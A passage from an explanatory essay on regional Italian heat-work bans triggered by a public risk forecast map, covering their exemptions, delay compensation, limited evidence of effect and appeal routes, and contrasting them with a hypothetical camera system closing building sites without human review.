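Norway and Finland already give this protection to safety representatives who halt work. Without it, a supervisor facing a claim for a day's lost production would have a strong personal reason to release the machine.

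### When a forecast stops the work

Public authorities can also make a measurement or model the trigger for stopping work. The methane rule for American mines does this for individual machines, and Italian regions have done it for whole economic sectors.

Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Ordinanza del Presidente della Giunta Regionale 3 giugno 2026, n. 72* (2026) banned work with prolonged exposure to the sun between 12:30 and 4 p.m. until September 15 at building sites, quarries, farms, plant nurseries and some logistics yards. The ban applied only on days and in areas where a national map called Worklimate showed a "high" risk at noon for people doing intense physical work in the sun. Italy's workers' compensation institute and national research council produce the map. The map has four risk levels, and users can adjust it for sun exposure and effort, according to EUROGIP's *Italy*.

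The region's president signed the ordinance once, in June, under emergency public health powers. After that, the forecast determined which days it applied. No official reviewed each day, visited a site or signed an order describing the danger there, as an American mine inspector must.

Other regions used the same trigger. The Lazio Region (2026) banned work during the same hours from May 26, including deliveries by bicycle and motorcycle, but exempted public administrations. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Heatwave emergency* names ten regions with such bans, from Lombardy to Sicily.

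Several provisions of Emilia-Romagna's ordinance limit the disruption caused by a mistaken forecast. An employer can avoid the ban by removing the prolonged exposure, for instance by working under a roof, rotating workers, giving frequent breaks in the shade or using machines with cabs. On high-risk days, building sites may start an hour earlier and finish an hour later than local noise rules normally allow, except in some busy seaside towns. A contractor could recover up to two of the three and a half hours lost to the ban this way. Essential public services may continue if employers take suitable measures.

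The ordinance also deals with the delay claim that troubled the subcontractor. Under public contracts, a stop can be grounds for renegotiating deadlines and can rule out both late penalties and contract termination. Italy's wage supplement scheme can also cover work suspended by order of a public authority, according to Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms. These rules spread the cost of a stop beyond the crew and its employer, which reduces the pressure to ignore it. A private contract could include the same delay provisions for stops that an AI system calls.

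The region took a different approach for people who deliver goods by bicycle. Companies must account for heat when they calculate delivery times and maximum distances, changing their algorithms if necessary, without harming riders' pay or ratings. This removes some of the pressure to ride fast in the heat while letting deliveries continue.

Even when no ban is in force, employers must assess the risk from heat on their own sites and protect their workers. If the map shows a moderate risk and a roofer collapses on a black roof with no shade, the employer cannot simply blame the forecast.

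Evidence that such bans prevent injuries is still limited. Puglia introduced an early version for farm work in 2021. *Protecting outdoor agricultural workers from extreme heat in Puglia*, on the European climate platform Climate-ADAPT, says the ban has raised awareness but that evaluating its effects will take time. In California, the Workers Compensation Research Institute analysed data from 2002 to 2022 and concluded that the state's 2005 heat rules had reduced injuries on hot days, according to Safety+Health's *California's heat rule has helped curb injuries, workers' comp study shows*. But injuries fell substantially in all four industry groups studied, including clerical and professional work, so part of the decline must have other causes. California's rules also centre on water, shade and rest, and a ban on afternoon work might have a different effect.

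In their study of how Italian trade unions help protect workers from heatwaves, Errico and Di Nunzio (2026) find that relying on regional ordinances makes prevention fragmented and reactive, when employers and authorities should plan for heat in advance. An automatic trigger does not solve that problem by itself. It can warn an employer that tomorrow afternoon will be dangerous, but the employer still needs to have shade, earlier shifts and extra workers ready.

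### Challenging a stop that nobody signed

A company that objects to Emilia-Romagna's ordinance can appeal to the regional administrative court within 60 days of publication, or to Italy's head of state within 120. An appeal can test the rule, including whether the map is a reasonable trigger. It is little help to a contractor who disputes the forecast for a single day, because the stoppage will end long before anyone hears the case.

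That seems tolerable here because each stop is short and the same for everyone. The map is public, so a contractor can see the result that triggered the ban and compare it with the weather. The forecast also comes early enough for the contractor to rearrange the day. Nobody has accused the contractor of anything, and the ban ends at 4 p.m. without them having to persuade an official.

A public authority that let a camera system close building sites would have none of these advantages. The system would judge one company from pictures that the company's competitors and the public could not see. A closure might last for days, and the company might be unable to find out why the software had reached its result. The South African court could reopen most of the Kopanang mine because the inspector's order identified the faults and where they were. Without similar reasons for each closure, a court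 hearing an appeal would have no reasoning to review.

An authority could instead use the software to decide where to send an inspector first. The inspector would confirm the danger, choose how much of the site to close and sign the order. If the danger were too urgent to wait for a visit, the authority could alert the employer and the workers immediately. The employer would already have its own duty to stop the work.
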